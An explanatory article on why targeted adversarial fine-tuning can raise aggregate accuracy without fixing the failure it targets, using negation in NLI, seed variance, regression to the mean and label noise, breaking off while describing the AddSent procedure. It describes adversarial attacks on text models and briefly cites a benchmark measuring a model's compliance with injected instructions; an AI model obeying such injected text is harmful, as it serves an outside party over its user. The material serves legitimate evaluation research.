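# Why adversarial fine-tuning can raise overall accuracy without repairing the failure it targets

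## Adversarial fine-tuning and what counts as a repair

Adversarial fine-tuning is a way of correcting a machine-learning model after its main training. Developers collect inputs that the model gets wrong, attach the correct answers, and train the model further on them. They use it on many systems, including language models that mishandle a word such as "not" and image classifiers that confuse two kinds of object. Developers usually judge success by aggregate accuracy, the share of all test items that the model answers correctly, but that share can rise whether or not the model stops making the mistake they were trying to fix.

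In a recent case involving negation, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city but Madrid would answer the second question. Yet when a model had answered the plain question correctly, it repeated that answer under negation in 37 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3-12B, an open model that changed its answer in 58.1% of cases on a set of factual questions, on 14,951 negated questions from the same source. They labeled each question with the answer to another question of the same kind, so the correct answer for a question about Spain might be the capital of Peru. The rate of changed answers rose to 96.8%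 on held-out questions, and from 46.9 to 86.5% on five other benchmarks.

Splitting the questions by the model's default answer shows that this gain is not a repair. Under negation, the model tends to fall back on one default answer for each kind of question. A model that answers "Paris" whenever it is asked what is not the capital of a country, for example, will be right for every country except France. Where the default differed from the original answer, fine-tuning raised the rate of changed answers from 53.2% to 94.8%. Where the two were the same, the rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. Fine-tuning also raised the share of the most common answer among the model's replies to factual questions of a given kind from about 9% to about 92%.

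The size of that fall deserves some caution, because Yoon and colleagues do not state which test items they pooled for the split, and for another of their training methods both split rates are well below the overall rates. The general pattern has appeared before, though. In its review of negation research, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark of about 400,000 sentences on which fine-tuning helped but did not fully resolve the problem.

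### Fine-tuning and adversarial examples

A neural network uses many adjustable values, called parameters, to turn an input into an answer. Training changes the parameters so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of labelled examples, and fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set. The network can learn any pattern that reduces its errors on that set. If "not" nearly always appears with one label, the network can do well by reacting to that word alone. A cue that predicts the label in the training data without requiring the ability being tested is called a shortcut.

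Much of the research on shortcuts uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradictory one must be false, and a neutral one could be either. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the labels with the premise "She didn't promise to help him", which entails "She didn't promise him help", contradicts "She promised to help him", and is neutral towards "She promised not to help him". Two datasets dominate the field. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 pairs that people wrote in a task based on image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia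 and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

Researchers use "adversarial example" in two senses. In one, a program creates the example by altering an image imperceptibly, or by searching for words to attach to a sentence, until the model's answer changes. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, ran an attack of this kind. Accuracy dropped substantially on entailment and neutral pairs and less on contradictions, and fine-tuning on attacked examples restored it almost to its old level. Contradictions probably suffered less because the model relied on a shortcut. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, review earlier work in which negation words were a strong sign of contradiction.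 In one of those studies, attaching such words to SNLI hypotheses cut accuracy on entailment and neutral pairs almost to zero.

In the other sense, a person writes or picks the example. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues gave paid writers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that the current model would mislabel. Other people checked the label, the researchers trained a new model on the results, and the writers tried again. When a program generates the attack, it follows a known rule, so the kind of failure is more or less known in advance. A sentence that a person wrote to fool a model may fool it for several reasons, and somebody has to decide afterwards what kind of mistake it was.

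Most projects find errors, name a failure type, build examples of it, fine-tune on them and retest. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, follows these steps. A small text model, ELECTRA-small, scored 89.8% on the SNLI test set and 74.9% on a challenge set of SNLI pairs that a program had altered slightly to change the label. Petrov read 20 of the errors and sorted them under headings such as word overlap and negation, then fine-tuned the model on a fifth of the 14,363 altered pairs and retested it on the rest. Accuracy there rose to 90.7%, while the SNLI score fell only to 89.3%. Negation accounted for four of the 20 errors Petrov read before fine-tuning and two of the 20 read afterwards. These six errors are too few for a statistical test to settle whether the model improved on negation, even though the overall gain was measured on thousands of pairs.

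### Classes, failure types and slices

A class is the set of items that share a true label, and per-class accuracy is the share of them that the model labels correctly. A failure type is a kind of mistake, such as ignoring a negation. The target slice is the set of test items on which that mistake can occur. These three often do not coincide, as a confusion matrix shows. Its rows give the true label, its columns give the model's answer, and its cells normally hold counts. In the matrix below, the error cells hold examples instead (P for premise, H for hypothesis). All the examples come from the test suite of Truong and colleagues, and the text classifier RoBERTa got them all wrong, even after fine-tuning on simpler negated pairs.

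| True label | Model answers entailment | Model answers neutral | Model answers contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | correct | – | P: I found his story not wholly convincing. H: I did not find his story wholly not convincing. |
| Neutral | P: He was here not ten minutes ago. H: He was not here more than ten minutes ago. | correct | P: He was here not ten minutes ago. H: He was here more than ten minutes ago. |
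| Contradiction | P: Not even then did he lose patience. H: Only then did he lose patience. | P: Not two years ago this company was ranked in the top ten. H: One year ago this company was ranked in the top ten. | correct |

Errors from misjudging what a "not" applies to appear in at least five of the six error cells. Per-class accuracy would spread them across three numbers and mix them with every other kind of mistake.

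Other failure types cover only some of the error cells. Petrov's example of a negation error has a premise about a company that "no longer manufactures" a phone and a hypothesis that it does not manufacture it. The model labelled this entailment a contradiction, an error in the top right cell. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes the failure slightly more broadly, with negation words pushing both entailed and neutral hypotheses towards "contradiction". That covers both error cells in the right-hand column. In *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* (2024), the failure is in the bottom row, where the model takes contradictions for entailment or neutral. The model had scored 89.2% on SNLI but got 62% on a test set made up entirely of such contradictions. On that set, accuracy on the contradiction class equals accuracy on the slice.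 For the error in Petrov's example, accuracy on the contradiction class would be misleading, because a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" can score very well on contradictions that contain the word.

Choosing the slice also takes care. Hossain and colleagues show that filtering for negation words can reveal little of a model's trouble with negation. RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, scored 87.9% on the development items and 88.0% on those that contain a negation. But when the researchers checked 100 such pairs by hand, they found that about half would keep the same label if the negation were deleted. They then built new pairs by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and labelled them afresh. RoBERTa scored 66.7% on these pairs.

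### Four results that a higher score can conceal

From here on, "repair" means a lasting improvement on the target slice that extends to new forms of the failure and does not replace it with the opposite error. A higher score after targeted fine-tuning could reflect a repair or any of four lesser results.

Sometimes researchers don't report whether the failure they targeted became less common. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, studied a test that adds a misleading sentence to the passage in which a model must find an answer. They tagged 40.4% of the errors as negation confusion, though one of the passages they print as an example contains no negation. They designed a training method to reduce these errors, but their summary table gives no rate of negation errors. It gives the score on the whole test, which rose from 88.43% to 88.93%. The tagged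 errors also came from ELECTRA-small, while they applied the method to ELECTRA-base, which is eight times as large and may have had other weaknesses.

A model may also improve only on items built like the training items. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a reading model on 400 passages from an earlier version of the same kind of test and closed more than 60% of the performance gap between ordinary and altered passages. The misleading sentence always came last in those passages, and the test's creators had already shown that a model can beat the test by ignoring the last sentence. Placing the misleading sentence elsewhere would test for transfer, meaning improvement on forms of the failure absent from the fine-tuning data. Truong and colleagues tested transfer for negation by giving RoBERTa constructions such as "not ten minutes ago" after fine-tuning on pairs with a plain "not" at the main verb.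 The model labelled every hypothesis correctly for 14 of the 48 premises, up from 12 before fine-tuning.

In other cases accuracy on the targeted items barely improves, and the average may still rise if the model gains on enough other items. When Hossain and colleagues added most of their new negated pairs to the training data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the held-out pairs derived from MultiNLI rose from 64.0 to 67.3%, still some 20 points below its score on ordinary items. The same method worked far better on pairs from RTE, an older and smaller NLI collection, where accuracy rose from 64.4 to 88.2%. Part of that gain may come from skewed labels, since nearly 79% of the new RTE pairs are labeled "no entailment" and a model could reach most of that accuracy by learning to prefer that answer.

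Finally, fine-tuning may replace the old error with its opposite. A model trained not to call every negated pair a contradiction may begin to miss real contradictions. *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details* describes a precaution against the reverse problem, a bias towards "contradiction". The fine-tuning set combined 100 new contradictions with 100 ordinary examples of each of the other labels. Yoon and colleagues measured a related kind of overcorrection. They also trained Gemma with direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The model then changed its answer in 100% of cases on the factual questions, a perfect score on the measure that the training targeted. However, the share of changed answers that were of the right type, such as a city when the question asks about a city, fell from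 99.7 to 42.8%. The share of cases with a usable answer, which is the product of the two rates, dropped from about 58 to 43%.

Overall accuracy can also mislead by making a useful fix look useless. Noghabaei (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation*, retrained ELECTRA-small on SNLI with automatically negated hypotheses added. Accuracy on validation pairs containing "not" or "n't" rose from 78.2 to 88.9%, while overall accuracy fell from 91.4 to 91.0%. Accuracy on the negation pairs rose for all three labels (entailment from 80.5 to 86.7%, neutral from 75.1 to 84.5%, contradiction from 78.9 to 91.3%), which is evidence against the model having learned the opposite error. These are the right figures to report, but they do not fit together. Noghabaei's filter caught 36% of the validation pairs, whereas Hossain and colleagues found negation in only 1.19%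 of SNLI sentences. A gain of almost 11 points on 36% of the pairs should also have raised overall accuracy by nearly four points, unless accuracy on the remaining pairs fell by more than six.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often targeted fine-tuning ends in each of these ways. Arithmetic and formal models show what can happen to an average, but not how often it does. Controlled experiments can trace a change to the content of the added examples if they include a matched control, which is a model fine-tuned in the same way on the same number of ordinary examples. Large data-collection studies track models over several rounds of new examples, but the model, the data and the amount of training tend to change together. Case reports show that a result occurred at least once in a system that somebody was trying to fix, but they seldom show why.

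## How an average rises without the targeted failures improving

Simple arithmetic shows how much each group of test items contributes to a change in aggregate accuracy. Suppose a developer divides the test set into slices, with every item in exactly one slice, and uses the same items and labels before and after fine-tuning. Then:

change in aggregate accuracy = sum over slices of (share of the test set × change in slice accuracy)

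Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 100 of them in the target slice. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 80% of the other 900 items and 30% of the target slice correctly, for a total of 750 correct, or 75.0%. If fine-tuning raises accuracy on the 900 ordinary items to 86% and leaves the target slice unchanged, the total rises by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points, to 80.4%. If it instead raises accuracy on the target slice to 90% and leaves the ordinary items unchanged, the total rises by 0.1 × 60 = 6 points, to 81.0%. A developer who sees only the total can't reliably tell which happened, because the two results differ by 0.6 points and the standard error of an accuracy near 80% on 1,000 items is about 1.3 points.

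By the same identity, repairing a slice can raise overall accuracy by at most the slice's share of the test set multiplied by its current error rate, which is 0.1 × 70 = 7 points in this example. Many failure types are much rarer, as negation is in SNLI, and a slice that makes up 1% of a test set can add at most one point. So when overall accuracy rises by several points after a fix for such a rare failure, most of the gain must have come from other examples.

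An average can also hide losses. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) looked for side effects after targeted alignment of language models against social bias. The pooled results showed no harm to untargeted attributes. When the researchers split the results by context, they found significant losses in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. They attribute this to Simpson's paradox, but gains elsewhere that offset the losses could produce the same pattern.

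The change in aggregate accuracy is the number of fixed items minus the number of broken ones, divided by the size of the test set. The 54 extra correct answers in the first outcome above could come from 54 fixed items and none broken, or from 154 fixed and 100 broken. *NeuRecover* (2022) describes a "shuffling effect" in retrained image classifiers, in which many items improve while many others get worse, even among items with the same true label. Per-class accuracy can therefore stay flat even though the model gets different items wrong.

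### A shift towards one label

A model can also gain accuracy by predicting one label more often. Suppose a test set has 600 contradictions, 200 entailments and 200 neutral pairs. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on contradictions from 70% to 85%, lowers it on entailments from 60% to 50%, and leaves it at 60% on neutral pairs. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 73%, although the model now gets 100 entailments wrong instead of 80.

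An NLI model typically gives each label a score and answers with the highest. If fine-tuning only raised the score for "contradiction" by a constant, every answer that changed would change to "contradiction". The model would then label all 20 of the newly lost entailments as contradictions, perhaps along with some that it used to call neutral. Fine-tuning meant to stop the model from labeling negated entailments as contradictions could easily have made that error more common while gaining seven points overall. Real fine-tuning changes more than one constant, so this is only a possibility, but the total doesn't rule it out.

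The effect of such a shift on overall accuracy depends on the mix of labels in the test set. With equal numbers of the three labels, the same changes in per-class accuracy would raise overall accuracy only from 63.3% to 65.0%. With 600 entailments and 200 contradictions, it would fall from 62% to 59%.

Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence*. They trained RoBERTa to find passages about social tipping points, where a small change sets off a rapid shift in a society. They began with 90 passages about tipping points and 90 about other climate topics. In each of four rounds, they studied the classifier's errors, added examples targeting one type of error and retrained it. Of the 161 test passages, 44 were about tipping points.

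| Round | Error that the added examples targeted | Aggregate accuracy | Accuracy on tipping-point passages | Accuracy on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 61.5% | 86% | 52% |
| 1 | Linking long passages to tipping points | 65.8% | 84% | 59% |
| 2 | Confusing slow climate processes with rapid change | 69.6% | 52% | 76% |
| 3 | Confusing theory with documented cases | 70.2% | 57% | 74% |
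| 4 | Taking reference lists for tipping points | 71.4% | 61% | 75% |

Over the four rounds, the classifier gained 27 correct answers on the 117 other passages and lost 11 on the 44 tipping-point passages. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy would have fallen from about 69% to 68%. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop in round 2 to a shift in the decision boundary, which pushed borderline tipping-point passages to the negative side. Several of the targeted errors were false positives, and labeling fewer passages "tipping point" overall would have removed some of them even if the classifier had learned none of the intended distinctions. The results do not show whether it learned them, because they break accuracy down by class and not by type of error.

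Perera and colleagues recommend watching Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, to catch such shifts. Kappa dipped in round 2 but ended higher than it began (0.337 against 0.284), so a developer who compared only the first and last values would have had no warning that the classifier now missed more of the passages it was built to find. Some users may accept more misses to get fewer false alarms.

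### Failures that disappear on retraining

Choosing target items because a model got them wrong makes some improvement likely even if fine-tuning teaches the model nothing.

Suppose that, of 1,000 test items, every copy of a model gets 500 right and 300 wrong, and the other 200 are unstable, meaning that each copy gets them right half the time. One copy will fail on about 400 items, the 300 hard ones and about 100 of the unstable ones. The developer collects these 400 as a failure set, on which that copy scores 0% by construction. The developer then trains a second copy in the same way, with no repair. It gets about 50 of the 100 unstable failures right, so accuracy on the failure set rises from 0 to 12.5%. It also gets about 50 unstable items wrong that the first copy got right, so overall accuracy stays at about 60%. Those new errors are outside the failure set, so a developer who checks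 only that set will miss them.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a fresh copy answers item i correctly with probability p(i), and the copies err independently, then the expected accuracy of a second copy on the first copy's failures is

sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i)), divided by sum of (1 − p(i)).

In the example, this gives 200 × 0.25 = 50 correct answers on 400 items, or 12.5%. If each copy got the 200 unstable items right 90% of the time, there would be 18 correct answers on 320 items, or less than 6%. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many items a model answers differently from one training run to the next.

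In practice, retraining a model changes which items it gets wrong. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 development items right and the same 526 wrong. A single run makes about 1,570 errors, so about two thirds of those errors are on items that at least one other run got right. Any two runs agreed on 93.1% of labels on average, so a second run should get up to about 22% of the first run's errors right. The true share is somewhat lower because two runs can also disagree by giving different wrong answers.

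The calculation needs no such allowance for tasks with only two possible answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks and reported how often two runs were both right. Their figures imply that a second run corrects 17% of the first run's errors on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 29% on QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and 33% on WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). Yet the standard deviation of average accuracy between runs was below half a point on BoolQ and QNLI. The 12.5% in the invented example is lower than all three shares.

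All of these runs restarted from the pretrained model. A developer who continues training an existing classifier should see fewer changed answers, because the new parameters start where the old ones ended, though neither study measured how many fewer. A matched control accounts for these changes in either case. If a model fine-tuned on ordinary examples gets 12.5% of the old failures right, then 12.5% is the baseline for the targeted fix. The same caution applies when people collect adversarial examples against one copy of a model and test a retrained copy on them.

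Regression to the mean can occur without retraining. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.5 answer 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, 20 times on their own and 20 times after a long stretch of meaningless made-up words. Average accuracy rose only 0.3 points, but the worst-hit tenth of the questions appeared to lose 20.6 points. To measure how much of that drop came from picking the worst questions after the fact, the researchers simulated both conditions by resampling the answers given without the added words, so there was no real difference between them. The worst tenth still appeared to lose 10.6 points.

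Zhang and colleagues also addressed this directly by picking the worst tenth using half of the answers and measuring the loss on the other half, which gave 12.0 points. So the made-up words did hurt performance on some questions, but the loss was little more than half the first figure. A developer can do the same by using one set of runs to find the failures and another to score the model before the fix.

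Choosing the best of several fine-tuned models creates the same bias. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that scored best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09%. Validation and test scores were more closely related for BERT-large, because some of its runs really were much worse than others. If a developer tries ten versions of a fix, the best validation score may therefore be high mostly by luck, and the developer needs fresh test items to find out.

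### How much a single failure type varies between runs

Chance affects accuracy on a single failure type far more than it affects a benchmark average. McCoy and colleagues also tested their 100 models on HANS, a challenge set for NLI shortcuts such as the word-overlap shortcut, in which a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. HANS has 30 kinds of sentence pair, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer in half of them. The table compares the spread in accuracy on five of those kinds with the spread on MultiNLI. For all five, the correct answer is that the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

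| Test items | Example | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | – | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | below 0.5 |
| Subject and object swapped | P: The senators mentioned the artist. H: The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | P: The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. H: The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
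| Conjunction | P: The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. H: The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | P: Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. H: The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 |
| Passive | P: The senators were helped by the managers. H: The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

If a developer compares one run from before a fix with one from after it, random variation in both runs affects the difference. For swapped subjects and objects, where the standard deviation is 17 points per run, a difference of about 24 points would be unremarkable even if the fix did nothing. For passives, a rise from 1 to 20% would be far outside the range of the 100 runs. A gain of the same size can therefore be strong evidence of a change for one failure type and almost none for another, and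 the benchmark score doesn't show which case applies.

The runs that did well on word overlap seem to have learned a different strategy from the rest. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found one group that made some use of syntax and another that treated a sentence more or less as a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so any path between them through parameter space passes through worse models. That may be partly why a little further training often leaves a shortcut in place, although the comparison did not test this.

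Larger language models have had less of this testing because fine-tuning them is expensive and researchers rarely repeat it with several seeds, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. The limited evidence suggests that the problem persists but shrinks with scale and with more data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset their last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's copies split into two clusters. One cluster scored near 0% because its copies never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. Yet the copies' overall training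 loss varied smoothly, with no such split. The larger model's copies all scored around or above the level of guessing, and so did the smaller model's once questions made up more than 20% of the mix.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar sudden, seed-dependent gains in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. It traced them to the point when a model learns which earlier words to use for a given task. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found less extreme variation across five fine-tuning runs of each model with the same data and settings. In the most variable case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on a measure of harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. All of these models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

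The starting model may matter more than the random seed used for fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on made-up statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using only examples in which all the cities came from the same part of the world. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new examples of that kind. Accuracy on examples that mixed cities from different parts of the world ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds changed little, except for models near the border between failure and success.

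Yang and Park's task is artificial. McCoy and colleagues found wide variation even though all their runs started from the same pretrained model, so how much each of the two sources of luck matters probably differs from task to task. But if Yang and Park's result carries over to real fixes, a developer who repeats the fine-tuning five times from one starting model could find the same improvement each time and then fail to reproduce it on the next version of the model.

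Some failure types are more stable than this. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared how language models trained with three different seeds handled a wide range of grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and only a tenth of the comparisons had a gap of more than 0.16. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to have low accuracy. The failures that developers target may therefore vary more between seeds than grammar in general does, since developers pick their targets from the things a model does badly.

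Scores on small slices of a test vary from run to run, even when nobody retrains the model. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) ran the model Qwen3.5-9B three times through a test of bargaining on a user's behalf. Its overall success rate was 30, 30 and 29%. The rate at which it complied with injected instructions, measured on fewer cases, was 57, 46 and 47%. If a developer had applied an ineffective fix after the first run, the second would have shown an 11-point improvement.

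### Changes to the test set and its labels

The identity at the start of this section assumes that the test set stays the same. Developers often change it, for example when they add newly collected items, delete faulty ones or move adversarial examples into the training data. Each slice's share of the test set can then change along with its accuracy. Suppose a model scores 30% on the target slice and 80% on everything else. If the target slice shrinks from 10% to 5% of the test set, overall accuracy rises from 75.0% to 77.5% with no change in the model.

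Overall accuracy can rise even while accuracy on every slice falls. Suppose accuracy drops from 30% to 28% on the target slice and from 80% to 79% on the rest, while the target slice shrinks from 10% to 2% of the items. Overall accuracy then rises from 75% to about 78%. This is Simpson's paradox in the strict sense, an effect the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951 (*When Numbers Mislead Us*, 2025). This reversal cannot happen on a fixed test set, where a fall in every slice always lowers overall accuracy.

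It is hard to make a new test set exactly as difficult as an old one. ImageNet-v2 is a replication of ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, even after researchers controlled for a measure of image quality based on human judgements. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that noise in that measure had biased the comparison. After they measured it again and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A developer who builds a new challenge set after a fix, intending it to match the old one, could similarly make it harder or easier by mistake.

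Wrong labels also distort the comparison, because they are concentrated among the items that developers target. Suppose a model gives the true answer 90% of the time on a two-answer test of 1,000 items, 20 of them mislabelled. It makes 98 real errors on the 980 sound items. It also answers 18 of the mislabelled items correctly, which the test counts as errors. About 16% of the 116 items in the failure set are therefore mislabelled, compared with 2% of the whole test set. McCoy and colleagues found likely mislabelled items among the 526 that all their models got wrong. In one, the premise states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report.

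If a share e of the labels in a two-answer slice is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 20% wrong labels, a real improvement from 30% to 90% would be measured as 38% to 74%, and a perfect model would score only 80%. Random label errors make a repair look smaller than it is, but systematic errors can make it look larger. If the same annotators made the same mistake in both the fine-tuning and test labels, a model can raise its score by learning that mistake.

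The gain in overall accuracy that Perera and colleagues reported came entirely from the test passages whose labels were least certain. GPT-4.1 labelled the passages, researchers reviewed the labels, and each passage received a confidence level. On the 89 passages with medium-confidence labels, the classifier's correct answers rose from 38 to 56 over the four rounds. On the 72 passages with high-confidence labels, its correct answers fell from 61 to 59, and it found 20 of the 28 tipping-point passages, down from 25.

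## Experiments that fine-tune on a challenge set and retest on it

An average can't show whether a fix reached its target, but a separate score on held-out examples of the failure might. Liu and colleagues built an experiment around such a score. They called it inoculation by fine-tuning, because it exposes a model to a small dose of the examples that cause it trouble. (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use a similar name for something else, which is to stop a model from learning a bad habit by explicitly requesting that habit in the training prompts.)

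The experiment uses an ordinary dataset and a challenge set, each with its own training and test items. The researchers train a model on the ordinary data and score it on both test sets. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap. They continue training the model on up to 1,000 challenge examples and stop once accuracy on separate ordinary items has not improved for five passes through the data. Finally, they score the model on both test sets again.

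Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and the ordinary score holds, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety and that the model could easily learn the missing cases. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model family, which did not adapt even after fine-tuning on challenge examples. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge examples probably conflict with the ordinary data, perhaps because label proportions differ between the two datasets or because a shortcut works in only one of them.

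They tried this on six challenge sets, five of them for NLI. On those five, they tested ESIM and the decomposable attention model, both trained on MultiNLI. The sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, adds misleading sentences to passages from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. On that set, they tested BiDAF and QANet, which answer a question by picking out a stretch of the passage. The table shows results for ESIM and BiDAF unless another model is named.

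| Challenge set | What sets its items apart | Performance gap after fine-tuning | Accuracy on ordinary items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | More than 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | More than 90% closed with 100 examples | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Largely unchanged | Held |
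| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Unchanged, though only 2.5 points to begin with | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | Closed with 100 examples (750 for decomposable attention) | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | More than 60% closed with 400 examples | Fell by 7% |

A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training data. Liu and colleagues infer that models failed the word overlap and negation sets because of gaps in that data, not because they were unable to handle meaning. Spelling errors looked more like a weakness of the model. The researchers suspected that ESIM failed on them because it treated each word as a unit, so they built a version that also read individual letters, but fine-tuning improved it no more than the original.

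Both inferences go a little further than the evidence. A model that fails to improve after 1,000 examples may need more of them, or longer training than a stopping rule based on ordinary items allows. The reported gains may also be slightly too high, because for each number of examples the researchers tried several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and reported the one with the best challenge score. Selecting the best result this way could hardly close 90% of a large gap, but it could matter for smaller improvements.

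### A closed gap without the ability

Liu and colleagues were suspicious of the numerical result because they doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from as few as 50 examples. One pair in the set has the premise "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" and the hypothesis that Tim has less than 750 pounds. Comparing 350 with 750 shows that the premise entails the hypothesis. But the researchers found three rules that label 82% of the set correctly without using the numbers.

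| Rule, in order of use | Items it covers | Items it labels correctly |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise contains either phrase, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

The second rule works because 95% of the items with "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis are neutral, but it would get the cement pair wrong.

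Per-class accuracy would only partly reveal the problem. The published counts imply that the three rules correctly label 100% of the neutral pairs, 97% of the entailments and 49% of the contradictions. A developer might think these scores came from a model that had nearly learned to handle numbers but still had some trouble with contradictions.

Liu and colleagues did not show that their models learned exactly these rules, but the rules would explain both parts of the result. Most ordinary NLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that applied the first rule to them would label them all contradictions, and its ordinary accuracy would collapse. A weaker form of this rule could produce the substantial drop they observed.

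Testing on held-out challenge items doesn't by itself show whether a model has learned the ability or a shortcut. If a shortcut gives the right label for 82% of the fine-tuning items, it will do so for about 82% of the test items, because the researchers drew both at random from the same set. A model that has learned the shortcut can score about as well as one that has learned much of the ability, and more test items of the same kind won't separate them. To be evidence of the ability, a score must at least beat the best shortcut anyone can find. Liu and colleagues left out an extreme case, a set of antonym pairs all labeled "contradiction", because a model could get a perfect score on it by always giving that answer.

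A fall in ordinary accuracy may reveal a shortcut, but a model can also learn one without any fall. In the negation set, the added words are always "and false is not true", and they never change the label, so a model can close the gap by learning to ignore those five words. Ordinary items don't contain them, so accuracy there stays the same. The fine-tuning then appears to have worked, even if the model handles every other "not" as badly as before.

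Later work on negation suggests that this distinction matters in practice. *ScoNe* (2023) tests whether models can combine negation with the relations between word meanings. NLI models did badly on it even after fine-tuning on other negation datasets, but succeeded after modest fine-tuning on *ScoNe*'s own examples. Those examples mostly use the word "not", as the paper notes, so that success may be just as narrow.

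### How Adversarial SQuAD works

The misleading sentences in Adversarial SQuAD come from a procedure called AddSent, which Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, designed to catch models that merely look for a sentence resembling the question. It has four steps:

1. A program changes some words of the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and swapping names and numbers for similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
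2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. It turns the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
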